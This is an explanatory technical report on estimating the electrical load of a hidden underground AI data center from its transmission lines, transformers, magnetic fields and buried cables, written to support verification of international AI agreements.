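# Power lines and substations as clues to underground computing sites

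## What a buried computing site needs from the grid

A data center is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The largest ones now train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they draw as much electricity as cities do. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need about as much as Seattle, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

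Computing sites normally stand in the open, where anyone with a satellite image can find them. A government or company could instead put one inside a mountain, in an old mine or a new cavern, with little on the surface except a tunnel entrance, or portal. The rock would hide the computer halls, including their number and size. The site would still need electricity, and because computers turn nearly all of it into heat, it would also need a way to remove that heat. Anyone searching for the site would therefore look for its connections to the outside, which are the cooling equipment and the lines, transformers and switchgear that bring in the power.

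Interest in finding hidden computing sites comes largely from proposals for international agreements to limit AI development, since a limit means little if one party can run a large undeclared site. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that the search for hidden computing capacity is the part of such agreements most likely to fail. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a mine or an excavated cavity a more practical hiding place than the seabed, mainly because technicians can still walk in to make repairs. They add that such a site may be easier to detect once built.

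### From the transmission line to the chip

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives charge through a conductor. It is measured in volts, or on the grid in kilovolts (kV), each a thousand volts. Current is the rate at which charge flows, measured in amperes (amps). Voltage times current gives power, the rate at which the supply delivers energy. Power is measured in watts; a megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site's load, or draw, is the power it is using at a given moment.

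Delivering the same power at a higher voltage takes less current. The heat a conductor wastes rises with the square of the current, so ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. Data center designers therefore keep the voltage high until the power is physically close to the machines, as Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2024) explain in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*. High voltage can't run all the way to the computers because it needs more insulation and clearance.

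A large site gets its power from a transmission line, which carries bulk power over long distances at 110 kV or more. In the United States, 138, 230 and 345 kV are common. A row of towers may carry one or more circuits, each a set of three conductors whose alternating voltages peak one after another. Before the substation, the line may reach a switchyard, where circuits meet and operators can connect or isolate them without changing the voltage. Transformers at the substation then lower the voltage, typically to between 11 and 35 kV.

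A transformer has two copper coils on a shared steel core. Alternating current in one coil induces a voltage in the other, in proportion to the number of turns. The power stays nearly constant, so as the voltage falls, the current rises. In an example from Ontiveros and colleagues, a campus with a peak load of 150 MW takes in roughly 350 amps at 230 kV, and its transformers convert that to roughly 2,500 amps at 33 kV. (In a three-phase circuit, power is about 1.73 times the product of voltage and current.) At 415 volts, a common voltage inside American data centers, the same load would need more than 200,000 amps, which would be impractical to carry down a tunnel.

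Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA) instead of megawatts. MVA measures apparent power, which counts all the current the windings must carry, including any that is out of step with the voltage and delivers no net energy but still heats the copper. The ratio of real to apparent power is the power factor. Ontiveros and colleagues put the usual gap between the two at about 5%, and say operators often allow for 10%.

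A 150 MW campus could run on two transformers of 80 MVA each, but an operator who wants it to keep running when one fails buys three. Installed capacity, the sum of all the ratings, is then 240 MVA. Firm capacity, what remains after the loss of the largest unit, is 160 MVA. All three transformers normally share the load, so each runs at about two thirds of its rating.

Medium-voltage cables carry power from the substation, and at a mountain site they would enter through the portal or a separate shaft. Switchgear (cabinets of breakers, switches and meters) divides the supply among smaller transformers of 2.5 or 3 MVA next to the computer halls. These transformers lower the voltage to 400–480 volts. According to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (2026), power supplies in each rack then convert the alternating current to direct current at 48 to 54 volts, and a regulator beside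 the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most of the AI computation, makes the final conversion. The voltage is then around one volt, and Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, put the current at hundreds to thousands of amps.

Sources name these voltage levels differently, so the number of kilovolts is a safer guide than the name. Lee and colleagues count everything above 1,000 volts of alternating current as medium voltage, Ontiveros and colleagues use "high" only for more than 100 kV, and *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power swings in AI training, calls a 13.8 kV utility connection "high-voltage".

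The power equipment nearest the computers is changing fast. A rack that uses 1 MW would need about 20,000 amps at 48 volts, so manufacturers are moving to direct current at about 800 volts. Lee and colleagues also expect some conventional transformers to be replaced by solid-state ones, which use power electronics to change voltage in much less space. But they place these at the medium-voltage connection, so a site that takes its power from a transmission line would still need big conventional transformers at the grid end, where an observer has some chance of seeing them.

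Most data centers also have backup power. Batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over within milliseconds and last five to ten minutes. Diesel generators start within about a minute and commonly have fuel for one or two days. Generators at large sites produce 2 to 3 MW each, so full backup for 150 MW would take 50 to 75 of them, plus enough air intakes, exhausts and fuel deliveries to run them. An operator who cared more about concealment than uptime could leave out most of the generators. Training runs save their progress at intervals, so a blackout would delay a run and undo some of its work, but not all of it.

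On-site generation is a more serious complication, because power an operator produces at or beside the site need not cross a public transmission line. Epoch AI reports that companies often combine a grid connection with their own power plant, and that the Abilene site was to start on its own gas generation and connect to the grid later.

### Three reference sizes

We use loads of 10 MW, 150 MW and 1 GW as reference points. To relate them to computing, we use the usual standard chip, Nvidia's H100, which went into many of the large AI clusters of 2023 and 2024. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever hardware provides it.

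Published power figures for 100,000 H100s run from 70 to 200 MW, mostly because people stop counting at different points. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, give the parts:

- Each GPU uses 700 watts, which makes 70 MW for the chips alone.
- The rest of the server (ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies) adds about 575 watts per GPU and brings the total to 127.5 MW.
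- Storage, network switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%, for a total of about 140 MW.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives about 130 MW and cites the datasheet for Nvidia's H100 server, so its figure almost certainly covers only the servers. Patel and Nishball give about 150 MW for the whole cluster, slightly more than the sum of their component figures, which suggests some rounding or margin. Teague and colleagues adopt the 150 MW figure and allow 200 MW for a cluster with newer, denser hardware.

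None of these is quite the figure that a power line has to carry. They describe computing equipment at full power, without cooling. Epoch AI, in its database of large AI data centers, puts the power capacity of a whole facility 20–50% above that of its computing equipment, which would make 180 to 225 MW for this cluster. But the database also puts average consumption at only 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Put the two adjustments together and the typical load comes out between about 110 and 180 MW. So 150 MW is a fair round number for 100,000 H100s, even if it is partly right by accident. (Patel and Nishball's estimate of annual consumption, 1.59 terawatt-hours, implies an average near 180 MW, at the top of that range; it presumably includes cooling.)

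At the small end, Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip. That is optimistic, since at 1.3 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip the same supply would run about 7,000.

| Load | H100-equivalents, counting computing equipment only | Usual grid connection | Something of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | About 7,000–10,000 | Medium voltage, such as 13.2 or 34.5 kV | One computer hall at a Microsoft campus, which Ontiveros and colleagues estimate at 9.6 MW |
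| 150 MW | About 100,000 | Transmission line | Five times the computing load of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer |
| 1 GW | About 0.8–1.2 million with the hardware of 2026 | Transmission line, with more than one circuit if the supply is to survive a failure | The average electricity use of Seattle |

The jump between the top two rows matters to an observer because it usually changes how a site connects to the grid. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that traditional data centers, typically below 30 MW, mostly connect to the local distribution network, while sites above 100 MW should connect to the transmission system. A 10 MW site can therefore get its power through the same sort of medium-voltage line or cable that serves a town or a factory. A 150 MW site will ordinarily need a high-voltage line and a substation with large transformers.

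The biggest AI sites are now at or near 1 GW. In late November 2026, the largest site listed by Epoch AI was Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic and had 1,037 MW of computing equipment. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had 946 MW, and Abilene had 824 MW. All 96 sites in the database together had 15.1 GW of computing equipment and 19.6 GW of total facility capacity. A hidden site of 150 MW would be large enough for serious work but still small by the standards of the declared industry.

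Megawatts are only a loose measure of computing, though. New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but less computing, equivalent to about 818,000 H100s compared with 1.11 million, mainly because the two sites use different chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year, so a given substation can support more computation each time the operator replaces the machines it powers, without any need for changes outside.

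An operator can also divide the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites of 5,000 each, which exchange data over long distances to train a single model. Each site would need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes use, which is below the smallest of the three yardsticks. They doubt that a site of that size could be found by its power use.

### Presence, size and purpose

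An observer of the electrical equipment outside a mountain may want to know whether there is a large load inside, how large it is, and what it is for. They may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

A transmission line that ends at a portal, with no factory or town nearby, is good evidence that someone planned to use a lot of power there. It is weaker evidence that anyone is using it now, since an idle line and a busy one look much the same in a photograph. The lack of a line is also limited evidence against a site, because the site could generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some American aircraft carriers could generate electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, which is enough for the middle yardstick.

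An observer can use transformer capacity to set an upper limit on the power a site draws from a substation. Someone who counted three 80 MVA transformers at the campus in the earlier example, and allowed 5% for the power factor, would arrive at 228 MW. That is about 50% above the campus's peak load of 150 MW, and it would exceed the load on an average day by more. A well-run site deliberately installs more transformer capacity than it needs. The limit doesn't include any power that reaches the site by another route.

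Purpose is the hardest of the three to determine from electrical evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the typical computing load as high, continuous and nearly flat between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, large refrigeration plants and factories that never stop have the same profile. Even when its load is flat from hour to hour, AI training looks unusual on a finer time scale. Thousands of chips compute together and then pause together to exchange data, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe swings in load within a fraction of a second. A photograph of a transformer shows neither the flat profile nor the swings. Recording the swings requires instruments on the grid, and an operator with enough batteries could smooth them out before they reached the line.

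Even when a data center is in plain view, its purpose can be unclear. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, and Epoch AI concedes that it is often unclear who is using the computers at a finished site. Other sources, such as a technician who has seen racks of GPUs in a tunnel, can say what the power is for but may have no idea whether the site draws 10 MW or 150 MW.

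## Calculating a load from lines and transformers

An observer who knew the voltage of a line and the current in it could calculate how much power it delivers. For a three-phase circuit,

P = √3 × V × I × power factor

Here P is the real power in watts, V is the voltage between any two of the three conductors (the figure in a name like "220 kV line"), and I is the current in each conductor in amps. The √3 appears because each conductor has a voltage of V/√3 relative to the ground, so the three together deliver 3 × V/√3 × I = √3 × V × I. Without the power factor, the formula gives apparent power.

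A 150 MW site with a power factor of 0.95 needs 150 ÷ 0.95 = 158 MVA. The current then depends on the voltage:

| Load | Apparent power | Voltage | Current in each conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10.5 MVA | 33 kV | 184 A |
| 150 MW | 158 MVA | 110 kV | 829 A |
| 150 MW | 158 MVA | 132 kV | 691 A |
| 150 MW | 158 MVA | 220 kV | 414 A |
| 1 GW | 1,053 MVA | 400 kV | 1,519 A |

The power factor is a minor source of error, since a value of 0.90 or 1.00 would change these currents by only about 5%. (At 230 kV the formula gives 377 to 396 amps for a 150 MW campus, so the "roughly 350" that Ontiveros and colleagues give is a little low.)

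A 10 MW site needs no transmission line. The Rural Utilities Service's *Design Manual for High Voltage Transmission Lines* (2015), a US government guide for rural electricity cooperatives, lists what common aluminum conductors can carry. Even the thinnest, 1 cm across, can carry 15 MVA at 34.5 kV on a hot day. Voltage drop is the tighter limit at this size. As a fraction of the supply voltage, it is roughly

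(P × R + Q × X) ÷ V²

where R is the line's resistance, X is its reactance (the opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's own magnetic field) and Q is reactive power, the part of the flow that delivers no net energy. For this site Q is about 3.3 MVA. Take a medium-sized conductor with 0.2 ohms of resistance and 0.4 ohms of reactance per kilometer, and the supply loses about 0.3% of its voltage in each kilometer. An operator who accepts a 5% drop could put the site 16 km from the nearest substation and supply it through a line on ordinary wooden poles.

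That line would be useless for 150 MW, because it would lose nearly 5% of its voltage in the first kilometer. The thickest conductor in the manual, 4.5 cm across, can carry only 108 MVA at 34.5 kV.

### Reading voltage and circuits from a line

Engineers choose the parts of a line to suit its voltage and maximum current. Some of those parts are visible in a photograph, though V and I themselves are not.

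The insulators are the best guide to voltage. On most steel towers, they are strings of ceramic or glass discs that hold the live conductor away from the metal, and higher voltages require longer strings. The Rural Utilities Service recommends three standard discs at 34.5 kV, four at 69 kV, seven at 115 kV, eight at 138 kV, ten at 161 kV and twelve at 230 kV. A 115 kV string is about 1.2 meters long and a 230 kV string about 1.9 meters.

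Those counts are for straight stretches of line at sea level. Thin air insulates less well, so at 8,000 feet (2,400 meters) a 115 kV line needs nine discs. Where the conductors end at a tower and pull directly on the string, the manual specifies two more. The last tower before a high portal could therefore carry eleven discs on a 115 kV line, only one fewer than a normal 230 kV line. Someone who mistook it for a 230 kV line would double the estimate of its capacity. Engineers also lengthen the string where there is salt, dust or industrial smoke, and some lines use one-piece polymer insulators, which have no discs to count.

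Counting discs requires a photograph from the ground or from a low-flying aircraft. A standard disc is 25 cm wide and the discs sit about 15 cm apart, while a pixel in a good commercial satellite image covers roughly 30 cm. The strings also hang vertically, so they appear end-on from directly overhead. An observer using satellite images has to rely on the size of the towers, the spacing of the conductors and the width of the strip cleared through any forest.

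Tower size is a rough guide to voltage, because higher voltages need wider gaps between the conductors and more clearance above the ground. But a long span across a valley needs a tall tower at any voltage. Britain uses the same pylon designs for 275 kV and 400 kV lines, and they can carry the same current, according to *Electricity systems and sources*, a page on EMFs.info, a British site about the fields around power equipment. Mistaking a 275 kV line for a 400 kV one would therefore overstate its capacity by 45%. Some operators also build a line for a higher voltage than they use at first, which a photograph of the towers would not reveal.

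The number of circuits is easier to determine. Six conductors make two circuits, usually on crossarms on either side of the tower. An observer has to leave out the thin ground wires at the top, which intercept lightning and carry no load. The two circuits may have different voltages. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) mentions American corridors where 345 kV and 138 kV circuits run side by side. It is best to count close to the site, because circuits can share towers for part of the way and then separate. *The GIST Korea Test System* (2026), a model of South Korea's grid, takes its circuit counts from the first stretch of line outside each substation because the highest count along a route would inflate the total.

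Conductors give some idea of the maximum current. On high-voltage lines, each phase is often a bundle of two, three or four conductors held apart by spacers. The extra metal can carry more current, but bundling also weakens the electric field at the surface of the wire, which would otherwise cause discharges into the air, so a 400 kV line needs bundles even if it carries little power. A four-conductor bundle outside a mountain is therefore good evidence of a very high voltage but much weaker evidence of a very large load.

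### What a line can carry

The power formula gives a line's capacity from its voltage, circuit count and conductor type. In *Modelling the high-voltage grid using open data for Europe and beyond*, Xiong, Fioriti and colleagues (2024) applied it to about 260,000 km of European lines. They took voltages and circuit counts from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and assigned each line a standard conductor for its voltage. They then multiplied √3 × V × I by the number of circuits.

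The ratings below are for a single circuit. The Rural Utilities Service figures are for one conductor per phase, 2.8 cm across, at a conductor temperature of 100°C.

| Line | Rating of one circuit | Share that a 150 MW load would use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 kV, one conductor per phase | 194 MVA in summer, 250 MVA in winter | 63–81% | Rural Utilities Service |
| 154 kV, two per phase | 452 MVA | 35% | *The GIST Korea Test System* |
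| 220 kV, two per phase | 492 MVA | 32% | Xiong and colleagues |
| 230 kV, one per phase | 387 MVA in summer, 501 MVA in winter | 32–41% | Rural Utilities Service |
| 345 kV, four per phase | 2,173 MVA | 7% | *The GIST Korea Test System* |
| 400 kV, four per phase | 1,787 MVA | 9% | Xiong and colleagues |

The Korean 345 kV line has a higher rating than the European 400 kV line despite its lower voltage. Both have four conductors per phase, but the Korean conductors are thicker. The ratings imply that a Korean bundle carries 30–40% more current than a European one. An observer who can count the wires but can't measure their thickness could misjudge a line's capacity by about that much.

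Heat limits the current a short line can carry. Current warms the wire, which must not sag too close to the ground or get hot enough to lose its strength. The same wire therefore has different ratings in different conditions. The 2.8 cm conductor in the table can carry 718 amps on a hot, nearly windless day if its design allows it to reach 75°C, and 972 amps if the design allows 100°C. At freezing, with the 100°C limit, it can carry 1,257 amps. A 150 MW load at 110 kV, which needs 829 amps, would overload the wire in the first case but be well within its rating in the last. Operators can also exceed the continuous rating for a short time; Korean planners allow 120–125% of it in an emergency.

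On a longer line, voltage drop limits the load before heat does. By the formula above, a line with 0.08 ohms of resistance and 0.4 ohms of reactance per kilometer would lose 5% of its voltage in just under 20 km if it carried 150 MW at 110 kV. At 220 kV, the same percentage loss would take nearly 80 km. Capacitors and adjustable transformers can make up some of the loss, so these distances are only guides, but they suggest that a remote 150 MW site is more likely to have a 220 kV connection.

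Over hundreds of kilometers, the limit is stability. The alternating voltages at the two ends of a loaded line are slightly out of step, and the power they transfer is about

V² × sin(δ) ÷ X

where δ is the angle between them. Near 90 degrees a small disturbance can pull the two ends out of step altogether, so operators stay well below that. Take a 400 kV circuit 300 km long with 90 ohms of reactance. At an angle of 30 degrees, it carries about 890 MW, half of what the heat limit in the table would permit. An observer can measure a line's length from a map, and for a 1 GW site far from the main grid that measurement could matter more than the thickness of the wire.

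Xiong and colleagues checked their method against the model that the grid operator 50Hertz publishes for its part of Germany. Their standard conductors gave a resistance and reactance close to the official values for 79% of the lines they could match. Some of the discrepancies came from lines with newer or weaker conductors than they had assumed. In others, the official data had twice as many parallel circuits as the map, which can cause a larger error than assuming the wrong conductor.

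Even a correct rating for the overhead line may be too high for the whole connection. The same current flows through every section in series, so the section with the lowest rating sets the limit. *The GIST Korea Test System* assumes this for circuits that are partly underground. At a mountain site, the limiting section could be the cable in the tunnel.

### Reading a transformer

The substation usually gives a tighter limit on a site's load than the line does. Engineers choose transformers for the loads they expect, but a new line often just uses the voltage of the nearest part of the grid. For example, a single 220 kV circuit could carry three times the load of a 150 MW site.

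A large transformer is a steel tank full of oil, with tall insulators called bushings on top where the conductors enter. Radiators on the sides cool the oil, often with fans beneath or beside them. As a rough guide, units at 110–138 kV are rated at 20 to 100 MVA, and units at 220 or 230 kV at 100 to 300 MVA. Higher voltages need longer bushings, so bushing length helps to identify the voltage.

A transformer's rating is hard to estimate accurately from the size of its tank. Suppose an engineer enlarges every dimension of a transformer by the same factor and keeps the magnetic field in the steel and the current per square centimeter of copper unchanged. The voltage it can handle then rises with the cross-section of the core, and the current with the cross-section of the windings. Both areas grow with the square of the length, so the rating, which is voltage times current, grows with the fourth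 power of the length. A transformer with twice the rating needs to be only about 19% longer. An observer who measures a tank as 10% too long will overestimate its rating by 46%, and measuring it as 10% too short will give an underestimate of 34%. Real designs depart from this rule, since tank size also depends on the voltage and on what will fit on a railway wagon.

Radiators provide a second clue, because larger transformers need more external cooling. The heat a transformer produces grows roughly with its volume, while the surface of its tank grows more slowly.

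Cooling also explains why one transformer can have several ratings. In American practice, each of two stages of forced cooling adds one third of the base rating for transformers of this size. A transformer rated at 96 MVA with natural circulation can handle 128 MVA with the first set of fans and 160 MVA with both. An observer who can't see whether a unit has fans, or how many, may be off by as much as two thirds. Air temperature and altitude also affect capacity. A course text from PDHengineer, which trains American engineers, advises buyers to tell the manufacturer if a transformer will stand above 3,300 feet, because thin air cools it less well.

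Counting tanks can also give the wrong number of transformers. Some large transformers consist of three separate tanks, one for each phase, and an observer could mistake them for three complete units. Reactors, which help control the voltage on long lines, also sit in oil-filled tanks with radiators but supply no power to the site. Public maps are little help. Xiong and colleagues left OpenStreetMap's transformers out of their model because they couldn't judge how complete the data were, and instead assumed a 2,000 MW transformer wherever two voltages met in a substation.

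### From capacity to a range of loads

Suppose that all this has gone well and an observer knows that the yard outside a portal has two 160 MVA transformers. Installed capacity is 320 MVA and firm capacity is 160 MVA. At a power factor of 0.95, those are 304 MW and 152 MW. At least three different sites would fit:

- The site is idle. The transformers may be live, but almost no power passes through them.
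- The site draws 150 MW. Each transformer runs at about half its rating, and either could take over the whole load if the other failed.
- The site draws 300 MW. Both transformers run at nearly full capacity, and a failure would shut down about half the computers.

An analyst can rule out only loads well above 300 MW, and only if the site has no other power supply. Most data center operators would choose the 150 MW arrangement because they sell reliable service. A government that trains its own models could tolerate interruptions and might prefer the extra computing.

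Lines also normally have spare capacity. The magnetic field around a line is proportional to the current, and EMFs.info's *Overall summary* puts the field beneath Britain's largest lines at typically 5 to 10 microteslas and at most 100. The maximum is higher partly because it assumes the wires hang as low as they ever do, but the current is also usually below its maximum, according to EMFs.info's *Summaries of fields from all power lines*. Xiong and colleagues allow for a reserve by multiplying each line's capacity by 0.7, an approximation for a grid in which power can take other routes after a failure. A site at the end of a two-circuit line has no other route, so its firm capacity is half the total.

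PDHengineer advises engineers to size substation transformers for anticipated future loads, so a new site may spend years with far more capacity than it needs. Epoch AI estimates that even a finished data center draws only 60–80% of its capacity on average. The substation may also supply other customers through medium-voltage lines or cables (feeders), and some of those cables may be underground.

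The next table applies these uncertainties, one after another, to a site known to be working. The 25% error in reading the transformers, the 30% share for other users and the half-finished site are assumptions chosen to be plausible.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Each transformer is 160 MVA, give or take 25% | 240 MVA | 400 MVA |
| The power factor is 0.95 | 228 MW | 380 MW |
| The operator keeps one transformer in reserve (low) or uses both fully (high) | 114 MW | 380 MW |
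| The operator has installed half the computers (low) or all of them (high) | 57 MW | 380 MW |
| Other users take 30% (low) or nothing (high) | 40 MW | 380 MW |
| The site draws 60% (low) or 80% (high) of its peak on average | 24 MW | 304 MW |

The high case is nearly 13 times the low one, but if the errors are independent, they are unlikely to all point in the same direction. Combining them on that assumption, by adding the squares of their logarithms, gives a narrower range of about 47 to 155 MW, with a middle value of 85 MW. This range is probably too narrow. An operator who runs without a reserve is likely to be short of power and to have filled the site with computers, so those two errors tend to occur together. An operator with something to hide might also deliberately depart from normal practice, for example by installing a third transformer that the site doesn't need.

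Even if images were sharp enough for the observer to read the rating off the nameplates, the full range would shrink only to about 32–243 MW, because most of the spread comes from how the operator uses the equipment. To narrow it much further, the observer would need information about the other customers and the progress of construction, or a direct measurement of the power flow.

### Measuring the actual flow

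The current in a line produces a magnetic field that anyone standing nearby can measure. At any instant the currents in the three conductors add up to zero, so their fields largely cancel at a distance. The remainder falls with the square of the distance, which is why EPRI's *Exposure to Magnetic Fields*, from the American utilities' research institute, states that doubling the distance leaves about 25% of the field. For three conductors side by side, the field in microteslas is roughly

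0.35 × I × s ÷ r²

where s is the spacing between neighboring conductors and r is the distance from the line, both in meters. A 150 MW load at 220 kV, with 414 amps and a spacing of 6 meters, would produce about 0.09 microteslas at 100 meters and 0.01 at 300 meters. Values that EMFs.info calculates from a year of recorded loads are similar. The average for 43 British lines at 275 and 400 kV is 4 microteslas beneath the line, 0.136 at 100 meters and 0.015 at 300 meters.

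Good magnetometers can detect fields far weaker than these. But other lines, house wiring and machinery produce fields at the same frequency, so to measure a load accurately, a sensor should be within about 100 meters of a large line and closer to a small one. The field of a typical British 33 kV or 11 kV line falls to 0.1 microteslas within 10 to 40 meters. Underground cables are harder to measure from a distance because their fields drop off faster than those of overhead lines, as Germany's radiation protection office, BfS, points out.

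Companies have measured power flows this way for years. The American energy-data company Genscape's patent *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow* describes sensors that record the magnetic field and compare its timing with that of the line's electric field. A line's voltage stays nearly constant, so the current is enough to estimate the power, and the timing shows which way the power flows. Genscape wanted to estimate the output of power stations from outside. The same measurement would work for a large load, and the direction of flow would show whether a site was exporting power from its own generators.

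Power Systems Design's *Genscape Transmission RT service offers real-time transmission, congestion & flow data* (2013) describes a network of monitors that covered more than 1,500 extra-high-voltage lines in the United States and sold the results to electricity traders. The business is still active, and Yes Energy's *Live Power Intelligence Secures US Patent No. 12,566,197 for Remote Power Flow* (2026) announced a new patent on remote measurement in March 2026. These are sellers' accounts, so they are better evidence that the method works than of how accurate it is.

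Pipeline companies, whose position is closer to an inspector's, use similar sensors because they often struggle to get load data from a power line's operator. They need the data because power lines can induce currents that corrode nearby pipelines. *A Non-Contact Remote Monitoring System for Measurement of AC Transmission Line Power* (Mamillo and Pinney, 2021) describes ground sensors that let pipeline owners measure the power flow themselves in real time.

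An observer mainly needs to know the geometry. Because the field falls with the square of the distance, a 5% error in the distance to the wires causes an error of about 10% in the current. Another patent, *Method and system for monitoring power flow through an electric power transmission*, explains that a tower with several circuits is harder to measure because their fields overlap and each circuit may carry a different amount of power in a different direction. The observer then needs several measurements to tell the circuits apart.

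A transmission line may run for tens of kilometers across open country, and anyone who can reach it there can measure the flow without approaching the site's portal. The drawback is that the line may supply other customers between the sensor and the site. A sensor left in place for weeks could record whether the load changed between day and night, and a fast enough one might record the rapid swings of AI training, unless batteries smoothed them out. In a country that forbids such measurements, someone would have to plant the sensor secretly.

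Sag can also indicate current, though less directly. Genscape (2017) placed ground sensors beneath 345 kV lines in the United States, used the shape of the magnetic field to work out how low the wires hung, and estimated their temperature from the sag. In principle, someone could measure the sag from photographs instead, but the effect is small at moderate loads. The Rural Utilities Service table implies that, on a hot day, the 2.8 cm conductor would reach about 49°C at 123 amps and about 57°C at 414 amps, the current for a 150 MW load at 220 kV. On a 300-meter span that sags by 8 meters, that 8°C difference would lower the wire by at most about 30 cm, which a change in wind or sunshine could also do.

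Heat and noise from the substation are cruder clues to the load. Suppose each 160 MVA transformer loses 80 kilowatts whenever it is live and another 450 kilowatts at full load, which are plausible values. The heat from the current rises with the square of the load, so a yard with two transformers would give off about 160 kilowatts if the site were idle, 380 if it drew 150 MW and 1,040 if it drew 300 MW. A thermal camera near the fence could perhaps distinguish the idle site from the busiest one. This is much harder from orbit because a yard of 5,000 square meters can absorb several megawatts of sunlight at noon.

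The fans might help to distinguish a 150 MW load from a 300 MW one. At 150 MW each transformer carries 79 MVA, which natural cooling can handle, while at 300 MW each needs both sets of fans. However, a hot day or a cautious operator could mean that fans run at the lower load too. The transformer's hum is less useful because most of it comes from the steel core, which vibrates whenever the transformer is live, even without a load. Utilities do inspect transformers with thermal cameras and microphones, but they work close up and already know the rating, so this is far from showing that an outsider could estimate a load.

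The US military has also tried to detect electrical activity inside underground sites directly. *Counter Underground Facilities*, a set of slides by Duckworth from a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes networks of acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors on the ground and a low-flying aircraft used to search for electromagnetic sources at depth. The team tested the aircraft over a deep facility, with generators whose position and output the team could check. The slides are evidence of a working prototype, but they contain no figures for range or accuracy and don't establish that it could distinguish a 10 MW load from a 150 MW one.

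## What can be put underground and what still shows

The estimates so far assume that the line and the transformers are in the open. An operator could bury the line, put the transformers inside the mountain, or do both. The builders of the Dinorwig power station in north Wales did both around 1980. Dinorwig, a pumped-storage station, pumps water uphill when electricity is plentiful and lets it run back through turbines when demand peaks. The Engineer's *Dinorwig pumped hydro station gets cable upgrade* gives its maximum output as 1,728 MW. The turbines, transformers and switchgear are inside the mountain Elidir Fawr, and the power leaves through 400 kV cables that run underground for up to 12 km.

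The cables also bring power in. *Dinorwig Power Station*, a page from the plant's operator, ENGIE, lists six transformers and a rating of 312 MVA for each motor, or about 1,870 MVA when all six pump at once. So a buried supply for a load well over 1 GW has existed for about forty years.

### Heat and current in a buried cable

Air insulates the bare wires of an overhead line and carries away their heat. A buried conductor needs its own insulation, usually a thick layer of cross-linked polyethylene (a heat-resistant plastic) or, in older cables, oil-soaked paper. National Grid's *Undergrounding high voltage electricity transmission lines* explains that the insulation and the ground tend to hold heat in, so engineers use a thicker conductor, which has less resistance and loses less power as heat.

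The conductor settles at a temperature above that of the ground by roughly

I² × R × T

where I is the current, R is the conductor's resistance per meter and T is the thermal resistance of everything between the copper and the surface. The plastic can withstand about 90°C. Figures for T appear in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Study of the Potential for Cost Reduction in Undergrounding Transmission Lines* (2025), which the engineering firm Ramboll wrote for the British government. For a cable 1.5 meters deep, the soil contributes 0.718, meaning that each watt of heat per meter of cable warms it by 0.718°C. For a cable in a water-filled bore 20 meters down, the figure is 1.279. If the surroundings were the only obstacle to the heat, the deeper cable could carry about 25% less current.

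How hard a buried transmission line is to hide depends partly on how much power it carries. To match a large 400 kV overhead line with two circuits, which can carry thousands of megawatts, National Grid may need 12 cables in four trenches and a construction strip up to 65 meters wide. A 150 MW load at 132 kV would need only three cables in a single trench, because it draws 691 amps and Ramboll gives standard cables a capacity of up to 1,500. A 1 GW load at 400 kV draws 1,519 amps, about the limit for three cables, and an operator who wanted the supply to survive a fault would need at least six.

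Heat from the cables is unlikely to reveal their route. Suppose a 150 MW site uses three 220 kV cables, each with a resistance of 0.04 ohms per kilometer. At 414 amps, each cable gives off about 7 watts per meter, for a total of 21. Spread over a strip a few meters wide, that is less than 10 watts per square meter, compared with several hundred from the sun on a clear day.

### Charging current and length

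In an underground cable, the conductor and the metal sheath around it are separated by insulation, so they act as a capacitor. Alternating voltage charges and discharges this capacitor 50 or 60 times a second, so a charging current flows even if the site at the far end uses no power. This current is much smaller in overhead lines because their wires hang meters apart.

According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, a 400 kV circuit with one large copper cable per phase produces about 10 Mvar of reactive power per kilometer. (A Mvar is a million volt-amperes of reactive power, the Q in the earlier formula for voltage drop.) The charging current is therefore

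10,000,000 ÷ (√3 × 400,000) = 14.4 amps per kilometer

This current is a quarter of a cycle out of step with the current that delivers real power, so the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle:

total² = load² + charging²

The next table assumes that the cable can carry 1,500 amps and that the grid end supplies all of the charging current.

| Length of 400 kV cable | Charging current | Real power the cable can still deliver |
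|---|---|---|
| 12 km | 173 A | 1,032 MW |
| 20 km | 289 A | 1,020 MW |
| 50 km | 722 A | 911 MW |
| 80 km | 1,155 A | 663 MW |
| 100 km | 1,443 A | 283 MW |
| 104 km | 1,500 A | None |

At 20 km the loss is trivial. Voltage becomes a problem well before charging current uses up the cable's capacity, because the reactive power raises the voltage, especially when the load is low. British planning rules allow at most 225 Mvar per circuit. The cable in the table would reach that limit at about 22 km, and a 275 kV cable, at 5 Mvar per kilometer, at 45 km. Beyond those lengths, the operator has to install shunt reactors to absorb the surplus.

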